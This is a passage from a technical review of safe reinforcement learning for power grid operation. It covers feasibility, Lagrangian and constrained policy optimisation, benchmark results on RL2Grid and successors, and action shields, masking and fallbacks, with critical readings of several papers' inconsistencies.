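The upper five methods shape training but don't restrict the finished policy's actions. Most of the lower four act between the policy and the grid, so they can give stronger guarantees. Barrier functions are in the upper group only because the review treats them as a term in the objective. Control engineers also use them to filter each action, and that use belongs in the lower group.

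The projection row covers two kinds of method. Some project each action onto the set that physical rules allow, and these can enforce an every-step limit. Others, such as constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and its projection-based variant, correct the policy after each training update so that it satisfies a budget on expected cost. Wachi and colleagues list both CPO and its variant under expected cumulative constraints and credit neither with a safety guarantee. At best, they would produce a policy that meets its CMDP budget, which the erratic policy also does. An operator who hears that a controller uses projection should ask whether it projects each action or only corrects the policy during training.

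Even real guarantees hold only under conditions, most of which Su and colleagues state in their review. A safety layer that approximates the grid with linear equations may allow an action that violates a constraint under the full equations. Projection, Lyapunov methods and shields can all allow brief violations if the real system differs from the model they use. The review therefore recommends adding outside verification, a fallback or a safety margin.

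A guarantee also covers only the limit the designer supplied. A shield that tests line loading only in the base case would have approved the 240 MW flow on the three-line corridor described earlier, even though that flow fails the N-1 test.

### When no action satisfies every limit

A hard constraint can be satisfied only if a permitted action exists. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls a state infeasible if no policy can satisfy the constraint from there. A policy can meet every limit at each step and still end up in such a state.

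Suppose the corridor has a limit of 200 MW and now carries 180 MW. Demand in the city is about to rise by 10 MW a minute for ten minutes, and the plants near the city can raise their output by only 5 MW a minute. Whatever the controller does, the flow will reach 230 MW. The state is already infeasible, even though the flow is still within the limit. The controller would have had to bring the flow down to 150 MW before the rise began.

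This suggests a better quantity to constrain than the present flow. Let h(s) be the amount by which a state s exceeds the limit, negative when there is room to spare. The feasibility value is

V(s) = min over policies of (max over future steps t of h(s_t))

which is the worst future violation under the best possible policy. A state is feasible if V(s) is zero or less. In the example, h is −20 MW at a flow of 180 MW, which looks comfortable, while V is +30 MW. At 150 MW, V is exactly zero.

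Yang and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulated car that has to brake before an obstacle. A controller that planned only five steps ahead, with no condition on the plan's final state, drove into a region where even full braking could not prevent a violation. Planning further ahead solved this. They also used reinforcement learning to train a policy under a constraint that covered only the next step but accounted for later safety. After 50 training steps the policy still ran into infeasibility, but after 10,000 it stayed safe. So infeasibility can come from a badly designed constraint or from an unfinished policy. For a grid, checking only the next five minutes is equivalent to planning too few steps ahead.

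If the limits had to hold under every possible sequence of random outages, no state would be feasible, because enough outages can black out any grid. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) argues more generally that strict satisfaction at every step is impractical when the outcome of an action is random, and aims for satisfaction with high probability instead. Grid operators handle the same difficulty by requiring the limits to hold only for the faults on a contingency list.

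Faults that aren't on the contingency list still happen, and after a listed fault the grid often can't meet the N-1 criterion again immediately. The controller then needs a rule for which limit to relax. One option is the formulation that *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows, in which the policy maximises reward in feasible states and minimises the size of future violations in infeasible ones.

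Another approach is to rank the constraints. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy to maximize its first objective, then to improve the second without doing worse on the first, and so on. *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares policies by how many of the ranked constraints they meet, and by reward only if they meet them all. Doing better on a constraint that is already met doesn't count, so the policy doesn't sacrifice everything else for a trivial gain on a higher-ranked constraint.

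Electricity markets already use a cruder version of a strict ranking, based on penalty prices. The *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024) from AEMO, the Australian market operator, gives each type of constraint a penalty factor and sets rules for their order of priority. The *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2024) from ERCOT, the Texas operator, caps the price of breaking those limits. With penalty prices, the dispatch software always finds an answer, but the prices reproduce a ranking only if they are far enough apart. If breaking a high-priority limit costs $50,000 per megawatt and breaking a low-priority one costs $1,000, the software will break the first by 1 MW to avoid breaking the second by 100 MW, which a strict ranking would never allow.

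The designer of a grid controller could rank the present limits on voltage and line flow first, N-1 security second and cost last. This fits the European regulation, which lets N-1 compliance lapse while operators carry out remedies. But a policy that reaches an infeasible state through its own decisions, as in the corridor example, would then also face the relaxed rules. The relaxation should therefore apply only after a fault. Before a fault, the designer has to constrain the feasibility value as well as the present flow.

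## Lagrangian methods: putting a price on violations during training

With a fixed penalty, the designer has to guess how heavily to weight violations. Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty weight during training instead. The designer sets a limit on violations, and the algorithm raises the weight while the policy is over the limit and lowers it while the policy is under. Most attempts to train a policy under a CMDP work this way.

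### How the price adjusts itself

Write J_R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, J_C(π) for its expected total cost and d for the budget. The CMDP asks for the policy with the highest J_R among those with J_C ≤ d. The Lagrangian folds the limit into one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The price λ is called the multiplier. The original problem is equivalent to a game in which one player picks π to maximize L, and a second player then picks λ to minimize it. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive and the second player can push L towards minus infinity by raising λ. If the policy is within budget, the second player can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L = J_R. The first player's best choice is therefore the highest-reward policy within budget, which is the solution to the original problem.

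A training algorithm can't solve this game exactly, so it alternates small steps for each player. In the policy step λ is fixed, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with r − λc as the reward at each step, and PPO or any similar algorithm can do it. In the price step, the slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d). Moving λ downhill gives

λ ← max(0, λ + η (measured cost − d))

where η sets the size of the step. The maximum stops the price from going negative, which would reward violations. A designer with several limits uses one multiplier for each.

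Take λ = 0.5, η = 0.05 and a budget of 5 violations per episode. If the next three batches of simulated episodes average 25, 10 and 2 violations, the price moves as follows:

- 0.5 + 0.05 × (25 − 5) = 1.5
- 1.5 + 0.05 × (10 − 5) = 1.75
- 1.75 + 0.05 × (2 − 5) = 1.6

### Why the price oscillates

The second update raised λ even though violations had already fallen by more than half. Each update depends on how far violations exceed the budget, regardless of whether they are rising or falling, so λ keeps increasing until the policy is under budget. By then λ may be far too high, which makes the policy overcautious. The multiplier then falls over many updates, and violations return.

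The redispatch example from the previous section shows a second cause. Suppose an overload could occur ten times in a month, each costs 60 to prevent, and the budget is five overloads. While the price λ is below 60, the best policy allows all ten, and λ rises by 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 per update, so it needs 240 updates to climb from 0 to 60. Above 60, the best policy prevents all ten, and λ falls by 0.25 per update, so the best policy keeps switching between ten overloads and none. Overloads may average five per month over training, but the designer has to keep one policy, which will either allow twice the budgeted overloads or redispatch more than it needs to.

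Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat this as a control problem. The standard rule adds up past overspending, which engineers call integral control, and integral control on its own tends to overshoot. They add a proportional term, which depends on the present overspend, and a derivative term, which acts when costs are rising:

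λ = max(0, K_P × overspend + K_I × accumulated overspend + K_D × rise in cost)

With K_I and K_P both set to 0.05 and an initial accumulated overspend of 10, the initial price is again 0.5. The same costs of 25, 10 and 2 now give prices of 2.5, 2.0 and 1.45. The price jumps at once and then falls as violations fall. The derivative term would be zero here if the cost before the first batch was at least 25.

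### Constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), from a 2017 paper by Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel, does without a price that builds up over time. At each update it does the following:

1. It estimates from the latest episodes how a small change in the network's weights would affect total reward and total cost.
2. It picks the change that raises reward most while keeping the predicted cost within budget. The change must also stay inside a trust region, a cap on how far the policy's action probabilities can move.
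3. It shrinks the step if the sampled data suggest that the full step would break the budget.
4. If the policy is so far over budget that no permitted step would repair it, it ignores reward and reduces cost.

A multiplier still appears in the calculation, but CPO solves for it afresh each time, so an old overspend leaves no trace.

The paper also bounds how far one update can overshoot. If the old policy met the budget, the new policy's discounted cost is at most

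d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the size of the trust region and ε is the most by which a single action from the new policy changes expected future cost in any state. With the common settings δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the extra term is 1,400 × ε. If the cost at each step is 0 or 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100 anyway, so the bound carries no information once ε passes about 0.07. In practice, approximation errors make CPO miss its budgets too. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) found in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it broke them on most of their simulated robot tasks, where Lagrangian methods did better.

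### With a zero budget the price never falls

Some grid limits have a natural budget of zero, such as the rule against splitting the network. The update then becomes

λ ← λ + η × measured cost

and because the cost is never negative, λ can only rise or stay put. The three batches in the example would take it from 0.5 to 1.75, 2.25 and 2.35. At the end of training, λ equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all the measured costs. Much of that sum dates from the first updates, when the policy was acting almost at random. The price therefore reflects how badly training began and says little about what the finished policy needs.

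When no violations are allowed, setting the penalty λ too high does no harm in principle, but it makes learning harder. Once λ is large, estimates of r − λc consist mostly of noise about rare violations, which hides the differences in reward that should guide the policy. Stooke and co-authors divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, which keeps the updates from growing but also shrinks the reward term. The usual proof that some finite λ is enough also assumes that at least one policy keeps violations strictly below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero.

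A designer can avoid the ratchet by tightening the limit slightly and allowing a few violations of the tighter limit per month. The price can then fall again, and most of the permitted violations are not real overloads.

### What happened on RL2Grid

RL2Grid is the obvious benchmark for testing these methods on transmission grids. It has 39 tasks on seven versions of the 14-, 36- and 118-substation grids. In 32 of them the agent switches lines and rearranges substations, and in the other seven it redispatches generators and curtails wind and solar. The switching tasks get harder as the list of available actions grows, from 50 to more than 73,000 on the largest grid. Marchesini and colleagues ranked actions by how long the grid survived when an agent used them, so the shortest list holds the most helpful ones.

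Each switching task also has two constrained versions. The first assigns a cost of 1 to any step when generation falls short of demand and another 1 if part of the grid becomes an island, with a budget of zero. The second assigns a cost of 1 at each step for each overloaded line and each line the simulator has disconnected for overload, with a positive budget for the whole episode. Disconnections from scheduled maintenance or simulated attacks don't count.

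The team ran each method five times, with a limit of 48 hours per run on ordinary processors. They measured survival, the share of a month-long episode that passes before the grid collapses. They also tested two rules taken from operators' practice. The idle rule does nothing while every line is below 95% of its limit. The recovery rule uses those quiet periods to return substations to their original layout, one at a time. These are the results for PPO with the 50-action list:

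| Grid | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and attacks | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, attacks and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

No method had a survival score above 0.29 on the larger grids, which is about eight days out of 28. The idle rule raised survival for all three learning algorithms on all four grids. DQN, a form of Q-learning, gained the most, rising from 0.07 to 0.86 on the smallest grid.

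Marchesini and colleagues tried Lagrangian PPO only on that smallest grid, where plain PPO does well. The Lagrangian agent failed to control the grid, often exceeded its budgets, and overloaded lines more severely than the unconstrained agents. They suggest that the constraints made the whole problem harder to optimise, so the agent learned neither to run the grid nor to respect the limits.

### Testing that explanation

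If the problem were just hard to optimise, a better-resourced attempt should narrow the gap. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026), in *MARL2GRID-TR*, made one. This successor benchmark divides each grid among several agents, and its experiments took about 120,000 processor-hours. On the 14-substation grid the team compared PPO, which controls everything, with MAPPO, a version of PPO in which each agent controls one region. They tested the trained policies on two years of data:

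| Controller | No constraint | Islanding budget (0) | Overload budget (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| MAPPO | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The best constrained agent barely outperformed a controller that never acts, which survives 18% of the month. It had settled on a single switching action that freed up some line capacity, and it made little use of its other actions.

The paper calls the constraint satisfaction "promising", but the survival figures cast doubt on this. Unmet demand or an island ends the episode and adds at least 1 to the constraint cost. An agent that survives a fifth of the month therefore exceeds its budget of zero in most episodes, and it looks close to compliance only because the overload task's budget is 50. On the overload task, a survival of 0.01 means the grid collapsed within about seven hours, and few policies could accumulate 50 overloads in that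 time.

The overload version did worse than the islanding version for both controllers, although its budget looks more generous. Optimisation difficulty alone doesn't predict that. A likelier explanation is that collapse stops the cost from accumulating, since nothing in the overload task's cost signal penalises a blackout. Suppose a line trips early in an episode and adds a cost of 1 per step while it stays disconnected. After 500 steps the agent is 450 over budget, and with the paper's step size of 0.05, a single update based on that total would raise the price by 22.5. The reward at any step lies between −2 and 2, so the penalty for each further step with the line out would exceed any reward the agent could receive, and it would lose least by letting the grid collapse. In the islanding task, the agent can't avoid the penalty this way because the collapse itself is the violation.

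Neither study reports how λ changed during training, so this remains a conjecture. A designer could test it by closing the loophole, either by applying both constraints together or by assigning a collapsed grid the maximum cost for every remaining step of the month.

Other details of RL2Grid's set-up may have contributed:

- **Missing penalty.** In the unconstrained tasks the reward includes a fixed penalty for disconnected lines. The constrained tasks leave it out and rely on the multiplier. In the successor the multiplier starts at zero, so an agent there begins training with less reason to avoid trips than an unconstrained one.
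- **Discounting.** The team chose γ = 0.9 for RL2Grid. One line that stays overloaded forever then has a discounted cost of 10. If the algorithm compares discounted cost with a budget of 50, as the paper's formula implies, the price never rises until more than five lines are in trouble at once.
- **Swapped budgets.** The main text gives the islanding task the zero budget, while the appendix twice gives zero to the overload task and 50 to the islanding task. The successor matches the main text, so this may be a misprint. If it isn't, the islanding constraint could never bind, because the first violation ends the episode, and the overload price could never fall.

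RL2Grid's result is weak evidence against Lagrangian methods in general because it covers one algorithm on one small grid, with a cost that may have rewarded failure. It is stronger evidence that a multiplier doesn't work out of the box on a switching task, and the successor repeats this finding with more computing power, a longer horizon (γ = 0.99) and a different division of control.

### A language model as a tutor

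Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, report much better results for constrained switching on Grid2Op. Their safety cost combines the share of lines over their limits with the share of network nodes whose voltage is out of range. A second neural network, the safety critic, learns to predict the future safety cost of each action. Every 200 training steps, a language model (Qwen-2.5-7B) proposes different switching actions for stored situations in which the agent earned a low reward. The simulator runs each proposal, and the algorithm adds the outcome to its training data. The finished controller doesn't need the language model.

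The useful comparison is with ACE, an existing method that also takes advice from a language model but has no safety critic. The table gives average survival time, in five-minute steps, and the percentage of steps with at least one violation.

| Grid and method | Survival | Overloads | Voltage violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 substations, ACE | 619 | 1.38% | 2.46% |
| 36 substations, ACE with safety critic | 684 | 1.50% | 3.67% |
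| 36 substations, full method | 1,028 | 0.82% | 1.44% |
| 118 substations, ACE | 190 | 0.85% | 6.79% |
| 118 substations, ACE with safety critic | 271 | 0.49% | 3.11% |
| 118 substations, full method | 357 | 0.42% | 1.73% |

The safety critic alone made violations more frequent on the smaller grid but less frequent on the larger one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the critic penalizes too many actions when few are available and gives better guidance when there are many.

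But the equations in the paper suggest that the constraint was never active. The policy is penalized only when the safety critic's predicted cost exceeds 1, and the critic's output always lies between 0 and 1. The multiplier grows only when the average prediction exceeds 1, and its update rule cannot lower it, so it never changes. Even if it did, it would affect only how the critics train, because it does not appear in the policy's objective. If the code follows the equations, the safety critic can influence the policy only by changing the internal representation of the grid that the networks share. The gains in the full method would then come mostly from the extra data, which a power flow simulator had checked.

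The survival figures also need some care. The average of 1,028 steps on the smaller grid exceeds the paper's stated test episode length of 864 steps. On the larger grid, 357 steps is about 30 hours of a one-week episode.

### Where priced constraints have worked

Researchers report more success on other parts of the power system. *Safe Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Volt-VAR Control in Power Distribution Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) uses a multiplier to train a policy that keeps voltages on local networks within limits by moving transformer taps and switching capacitors. On a large test network, it outperformed other learning algorithms and conventional optimisation. *Multi-Agent Safe Policy Learning for Power Management of Networked Microgrids* (Zhang, Dehghanpour and colleagues, 2021) applies a relative of CPO to microgrids, which are small networks with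 their own generators and batteries. It uses the AC power flow equations to calculate how each limit responds to the policy's decisions, and steers the updates accordingly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) trains a policy to disconnect customers after a fault so that voltage recovers safely. On a simulated 39-bus grid, the policy also coped with faults it had not been trained on.

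In these tasks, moving a tap by one notch or shedding a little more load shifts the voltage a little. A slightly better action therefore usually gives a slightly smaller violation, so the penalty can guide training. Splitting a substation changes flows everywhere at once, sometimes for the worse on a distant line. The value of moving one line to another busbar also depends on where everything else at the substation is connected, whereas Wang and Yu's network picks a setting for each device separately. Discrete choices alone aren't the obstacle, since taps and capacitors also move in steps.

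A voltage emergency is also over within seconds or minutes, so the algorithm can easily connect a violation with the action that caused it. A Grid2Op episode can last a month, and Marchesini and colleagues blame part of the failure on overload penalties that arrive long after the actions responsible. They add that early random switching often leads to states from which the grid can't recover. A poor switching policy blacks out the grid and ends the episode, whereas a poor voltage controller on a local network usually leaves the voltage somewhat out of range while data collection continues.

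Redispatch resembles the easier tasks because the agent adjusts each plant's output gradually. On the 118-substation grid in MARL2Grid-TR, PPO survived 0.67 of each one-week episode using redispatch, curtailment and storage, compared with 0.29 for doing nothing. PPO's best result on RL2Grid's redispatch tasks was only 0.25, so the task still has to be formulated well. MARL2Grid-TR, the later study, used a simpler reward based on average line loading, added an idle rule that also reconnects lines, and shortened the episodes on the 118-substation grid from a month to a week. None of these redispatch agents trained under a constraint, so their results show only that the task can be learned. Neither benchmark has tested whether a multiplier would then keep line loading within a budget.

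## Shields: checking each action before it is carried out

A policy trained with Lagrangian methods can still break a limit. A shield is a separate module that checks each action the policy proposes and blocks or replaces any it predicts will break a limit. This can keep the grid within its limits even if the policy is unreliable, as long as the shield predicts correctly and always has a safe alternative, but both conditions are hard to meet on power grids.

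### Computing a shield in advance

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the shield before training starts. To do this they need a specification and an abstraction. The specification is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this must always hold" or "if this happens, that must follow". The abstraction is a coarse model that must include everything the real system could do.

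One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. After the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for three seconds to limit wear.

The algorithm treats this as a game in which, each second, the environment picks any flow the abstraction allows and the controller sets the valve. The algorithm finds every state from which the controller can avoid failure forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then permits only actions that are certain to lead to such a state. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield takes less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 more.

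The shield always leaves at least one action available, because every state it allows has an action that leads to another allowed state. It blocks an action only if the environment could then force a violation. Both properties depend on the real system behaving as the abstraction allows. In tests on grid-world puzzles, a simulated car, an Atari game and the tank, shielded agents never broke the specification and learned at least as well as unshielded ones.

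The valve rule resembles the cooldown that Grid2Op imposes on a substation after a switching action, so the method looks suited to grids, but their size is an obstacle. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey with experiments, notes that the computation needed to build such a shield grows exponentially with the number of discrete states. Another exact method becomes impractical beyond four state variables, whereas a snapshot of even a small transmission grid contains hundreds of numbers. Of the 47 studies with hard safety guarantees that the survey found, six concerned power systems, and all six were simulations.

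### The one-step version for grids

Grid researchers usually skip the advance computation and simulate each action just before carrying it out. The loop is short:

1. The policy observes the grid and proposes an action, or a ranked list of them.
2. A simulator applies the action to a copy of the present grid and estimates the line loadings one step later.
3. The shield compares the highest loading with a threshold.
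4. If the loading is below the threshold, the controller carries out the action. If not, it tries the next candidate or uses a fallback, which is usually to do nothing.

*Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (2021) points out that human operators also control risk by simulating their options. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) describes a typical automated version. The controller acts only when a line's load exceeds 90% of its limit. A neural network ranks the switching actions, and the controller simulates them in that order and carries out the first that brings every line below 90%.

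A threshold below 100% leaves a margin for error in the simulation, which is only an estimate. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) notes that the simulation's accuracy varies. *HUGO* (2024), which combines a learned agent with a search for robust topologies, got its best results with an acceptance threshold between 85% and 95%.

### Masking before the choice, overriding after it

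A shield can remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses, which is called action masking, or override an unsafe choice afterwards. Suppose the policy gives a probability of 0.5 to opening a line, 0.3 to splitting a substation and 0.2 to doing nothing, and opening the line would cause an overload. Masking removes that option and rescales the others, so the controller splits the substation 60% of the time and does nothing 40% of the time. If the shield instead replaces the unsafe choice with "do nothing", the controller splits the substation 30% of the time and does nothing 70% of the time, so it becomes more passive the more often the shield intervenes.

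The two designs also affect learning differently. PPO assumes that the actions in its training data came from the policy itself. With masking they did, and *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) shows that the resulting update is a valid policy gradient. With overriding, the designer has to decide which action gets the credit:

- If the algorithm records the proposed action with the reward that the fallback earned, the policy learns that opening the line is as good as doing nothing, and it may go on proposing it indefinitely.
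- If it records the action that the controller carried out, it trains on a choice the policy didn't make. Q-learning can cope with this, but PPO may not.
- If it records the proposed action and subtracts a penalty for the intervention, the policy learns to avoid being overridden.

Krasowski and colleagues compared these options on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. The penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Overriding with a random safe action also beat masking on average. That ranking may not hold when a controller chooses from a list of switching actions, because for continuous actions the team's mask could only shrink the permitted range around its centre, which rules out some safe actions.

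For discrete actions, there is a good argument for masking invalid actions instead of penalizing them. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) explain why penalties can fail. Each time the agent tries an action where it is invalid, training lowers that action's probability. Because one network handles every situation, the probability also falls in situations the agent hasn't reached yet, including those where the action is essential. They prove that, under certain conditions, the probability falls exponentially with the number of training steps, and they confirmed the effect in video games. On a grid, a substation split might cause an overload on most days but prevent a blackout on a few. By the time the agent first encounters one of those few days, penalties could have made it extremely unlikely to choose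 the split.

But masking takes more computation than an override, because it tests every action instead of only the proposed ones. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) counts 66,918 substation actions on a grid with 59 lines. The greedy search described earlier took 184 milliseconds per decision on a grid of about that size. That delay is negligible for a controller that acts every five minutes, but it adds up to three weeks over 10 million training steps. Researchers therefore shorten the list of actions first, or run the test only when a line is heavily loaded. Policies trained with a mask can also fail without it, because the network never has to learn which situations make an action unsafe.

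### Malik's experiments

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, claims that a one-step shield makes safety a "runtime invariant", meaning it holds however bad the policy is. Malik trained policies with PPO on Grid2Op's 14-substation grid and tested them in episodes of 200 steps, just under 17 hours. The stress test forced a line out of service. The table gives averages over 20 episodes. Peak loading is the highest ρ on any line during an episode, and a veto is a step at which the shield blocked the proposed action.

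| Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshielded | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Shielded | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical, shielded | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled survival, but the results contradict the claim that it maintains an invariant. If it had kept ρ at or below 1 at every step, no episode could have had a peak above 1, but the average peak was 1.14. An outage can overload a line before any controller can act, but the hierarchical agent faced the same kind of outage and its peak averaged 0.85, so the outages alone probably didn't cause most of the overloads.

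The fallback is a likelier cause. According to the paper's appendix, the shield replaces a vetoed action with no action, without testing whether doing nothing is safe. The main text instead describes a shield that looks for the permitted action closest to the proposed one. The threshold also differs, at 1.0 in the main text and 0.98 in the appendix.

The main text and appendix also differ on the available actions. The main text lists reconnections, redispatch and substation changes, while the appendix allows only doing nothing or disconnecting one line. If the appendix is right, the agent can never reconnect a line, and every action except doing nothing weakens the grid.

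That would explain some odd results. Without any forced outage, the unshielded agent lasted 164 steps on average and the shielded one 188. The do-nothing controller in MARL2Grid-TR lasted about 1,450 steps on a 14-substation grid. The set-ups differ, but the gap suggests that Malik's agents did more harm than doing nothing would have. An agent taking random actions behind the shield lasted only 102 steps, although its peak loading averaged 0.96. Keeping lines under their limits was evidently not enough to keep the grid running, perhaps because disconnecting lines eventually isolates a load. The shield's formula tests only line loading, although according to one passage the shield also rejects actions that lead to islanding.

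The source of the hierarchical agent's advantage is also unclear. In the appendix, its two levels are the policy and the shield, which is also the design of the ordinary shielded agent. The hierarchical agent may have done well by rarely acting, which would fit its low veto count. A do-nothing baseline would have settled this, but none of the tables includes one.

Malik also ran the agents, without retraining, on a larger grid. All four versions survived all 200 steps there, including the unshielded policy:

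| Controller, large grid | Peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Unshielded | 0.88 | 0 |
| Shield only | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Hierarchy only | 0.98 | 0 |
| Hierarchy and shield | 0.87 | 12.4 |

This result can't show that the shield prevented a failure, because an unshielded policy also passes the test, and the difference between 0.88 and 0.87 is tiny. Malik nevertheless presents it as evidence that the architecture generalises. The paper lists 118 buses for this grid, but its 59 lines and 37 loads are the counts that Marchesini and colleagues give for the 36-substation grid. It also contains a leftover drafting note about two missing figures. The experiments support a narrower claim, that a one-step veto can help a weak policy survive longer after an outage on a small grid.

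Malik's shield also checks only the base case, so even a flawless version would not enforce N-1 security.

### When doing nothing is the unsafe choice

A robot can often stop safely, but a grid has no equivalent of stopping, because demand and wind keep changing whether or not the controller acts. Protection also disconnects lines that stay overloaded for too long, which is 15 minutes in Grid2Op.

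Suppose a line is at ρ = 1.20, and the policy proposes a substation change that would bring it down to 1.05. A shield with a threshold of 1 rejects the change because the result is still over the limit, and does nothing instead. The line stays at 1.20 and trips 15 minutes later, and its flow shifts to neighbouring lines. The rejected change would have removed three quarters of the overload, and another change at the next step might have removed the rest. The basic loop in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* has a similar problem, because it does nothing if no action gets every line below 90%, even if one action would have reduced the loading from 1.20 to 0.95.

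The simplest fix is to simulate doing nothing along with the other candidates and, when none of them passes, carry out the one with the lowest predicted loading. The shield still can't guarantee that the limit will hold, but it no longer selects an action with a large predicted overload when another candidate has a smaller one.

Other designs compute a fallback action. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a controller for local networks that hands over to an optimiser when the policy's uncertainty is high. The optimiser solves a simplified power flow problem for the next step, within network and device limits. This takes longer to compute than doing nothing, but it responds to the present state of the network.

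Even in a single house, a fallback needs checking. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (2024) describes a trial of a controller for a home battery and an electric car charger. If the controller proposes an action too far from anything permitted, the battery switches to storing and using the home's own solar power. The safety calculation then runs again to limit the charger's power, because charging the car at full power could trip the main circuit breaker.

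Krasowski and colleagues describe an approach from predictive control in which the controller plans several steps ahead and accepts a plan only if it ends in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If it can't find a new plan at the next step, it continues with the old one, which has already been checked. On a grid, the plan would also have to allow for outages, since one made for an intact network may be useless after a line trips.

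### Why one step is too short

A one-step check can't keep a controller out of the infeasible states described earlier. With 97 litres in the water tank, a shield that checked only one second ahead would let the controller open the valve, because the level could reach at most 99. But the valve must then stay open for two more seconds, and the level could reach 101 in the first of those. By then every option breaks a rule. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues compute in advance would have blocked the controller from opening the valve.

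A grid controller can trap itself in the same way. It might split a substation at 5 p.m. because that lowers the peak loading, then need the original layout ten minutes later when demand rises but the substation is still in its cooldown. A simulation that covers only the next step can't show this conflict. Malik lists the one-step horizon as a limitation and suggests longer predictions for overloads that build up with a delay.

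The computation needed to simulate further ahead grows quickly. With 50 possible actions and five-minute steps, there are about 2 × 10²⁰ possible sequences of actions in one hour. The alternative is to work out in advance which states are safe, as the tank's shield does, but that is possible there because the tank is a simple system.

Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022), in *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, did this for a house with solar panels, two batteries and a grid connection. The house must be able to lose its grid connection at any minute and supply itself for an hour. That is a small version of N-1 security, with one contingency on the list. The calculation runs backwards:

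1. Start with every battery charge that would be acceptable at the end of the hour.
2. Find the charges from which the batteries could reach that set one minute later, given the forecast demand and their maximum power.
3. Discard any that exceed the batteries' limits.
4. Repeat until 60 minutes have been covered.

The remaining charge levels form the set that is safe now. If the house is due to use 2 kW more than its panels produce throughout the hour, the batteries must hold about 2.7 kWh in total to cover that use, losses, and the minimum charge each must keep. If the policy proposes an action that would take the batteries outside this set, the shield substitutes the closest action that keeps them inside it.

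The team tested three controllers on 50 simulated days, using measured solar output and demand. The shielded controller never fell more than 0.00000006 kWh below the safe charge, which is within the solver's rounding error. The same policy without the islanding check fell short by up to 0.40 kWh, and an agent that was only penalised for shortfalls during training fell short by up to 0.67 kWh. The shielded controller cost about 7% more to run than the penalised one. Its slowest check took 0.23 seconds, well within the one-minute interval between decisions.

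This is much better evidence for a hard constraint than Malik's, because the shield tests the contingency itself and the measured violations agree with the claim. But the safe set describes only two batteries, whose charge changes almost linearly with their power, and the model leaves out voltage and line flows. The forecasts were smoothed measurements with added noise, and real forecast errors can be harder to handle.

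*CommonPower* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2024) describes a more general tool that the same group built later, which generates the shield automatically from a model of a small power system. It plans over several steps, allows for a range of forecast errors, and requires that the system can always reach a region where it can stay safe. In one test, a controller had to keep a house with a heat pump between 20 and 22 °C, using the previous day's outdoor temperatures as its forecast. A controller that assumed the forecast was exact failed after about 30 hours, because the weather was colder than predicted. Three versions that allowed for forecast errors stayed within the limits for the full 48 hours.

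These four were conventional optimising controllers. The learned agents in the same paper ran with perfect forecasts, so the paper didn't test the shield with a learned policy and a bad forecast together. CommonPower enforces line limits only along the forecast path, using linear DC power flow. Contingency constraints are a planned addition.

Switching actions would be even harder to shield, because each one redirects flows across the whole network. A transmission shield of this kind would need a separate safe set for each topology and a check on which other topologies the controller could still reach from it.

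## Projections, barrier functions and stability guarantees for continuous control

Opening a line is a yes-or-no decision, so a shield for switching has to test candidate actions one at a time. A generator's output, an inverter's power or a battery's charging rate can take any value in a range, so testing every value is impossible. But a small change in a set-point changes the flows by a small and predictable amount, so a controller can calculate how to correct an unsafe action. The shield for the solar house in the previous section worked this way.

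### The nearest safe action

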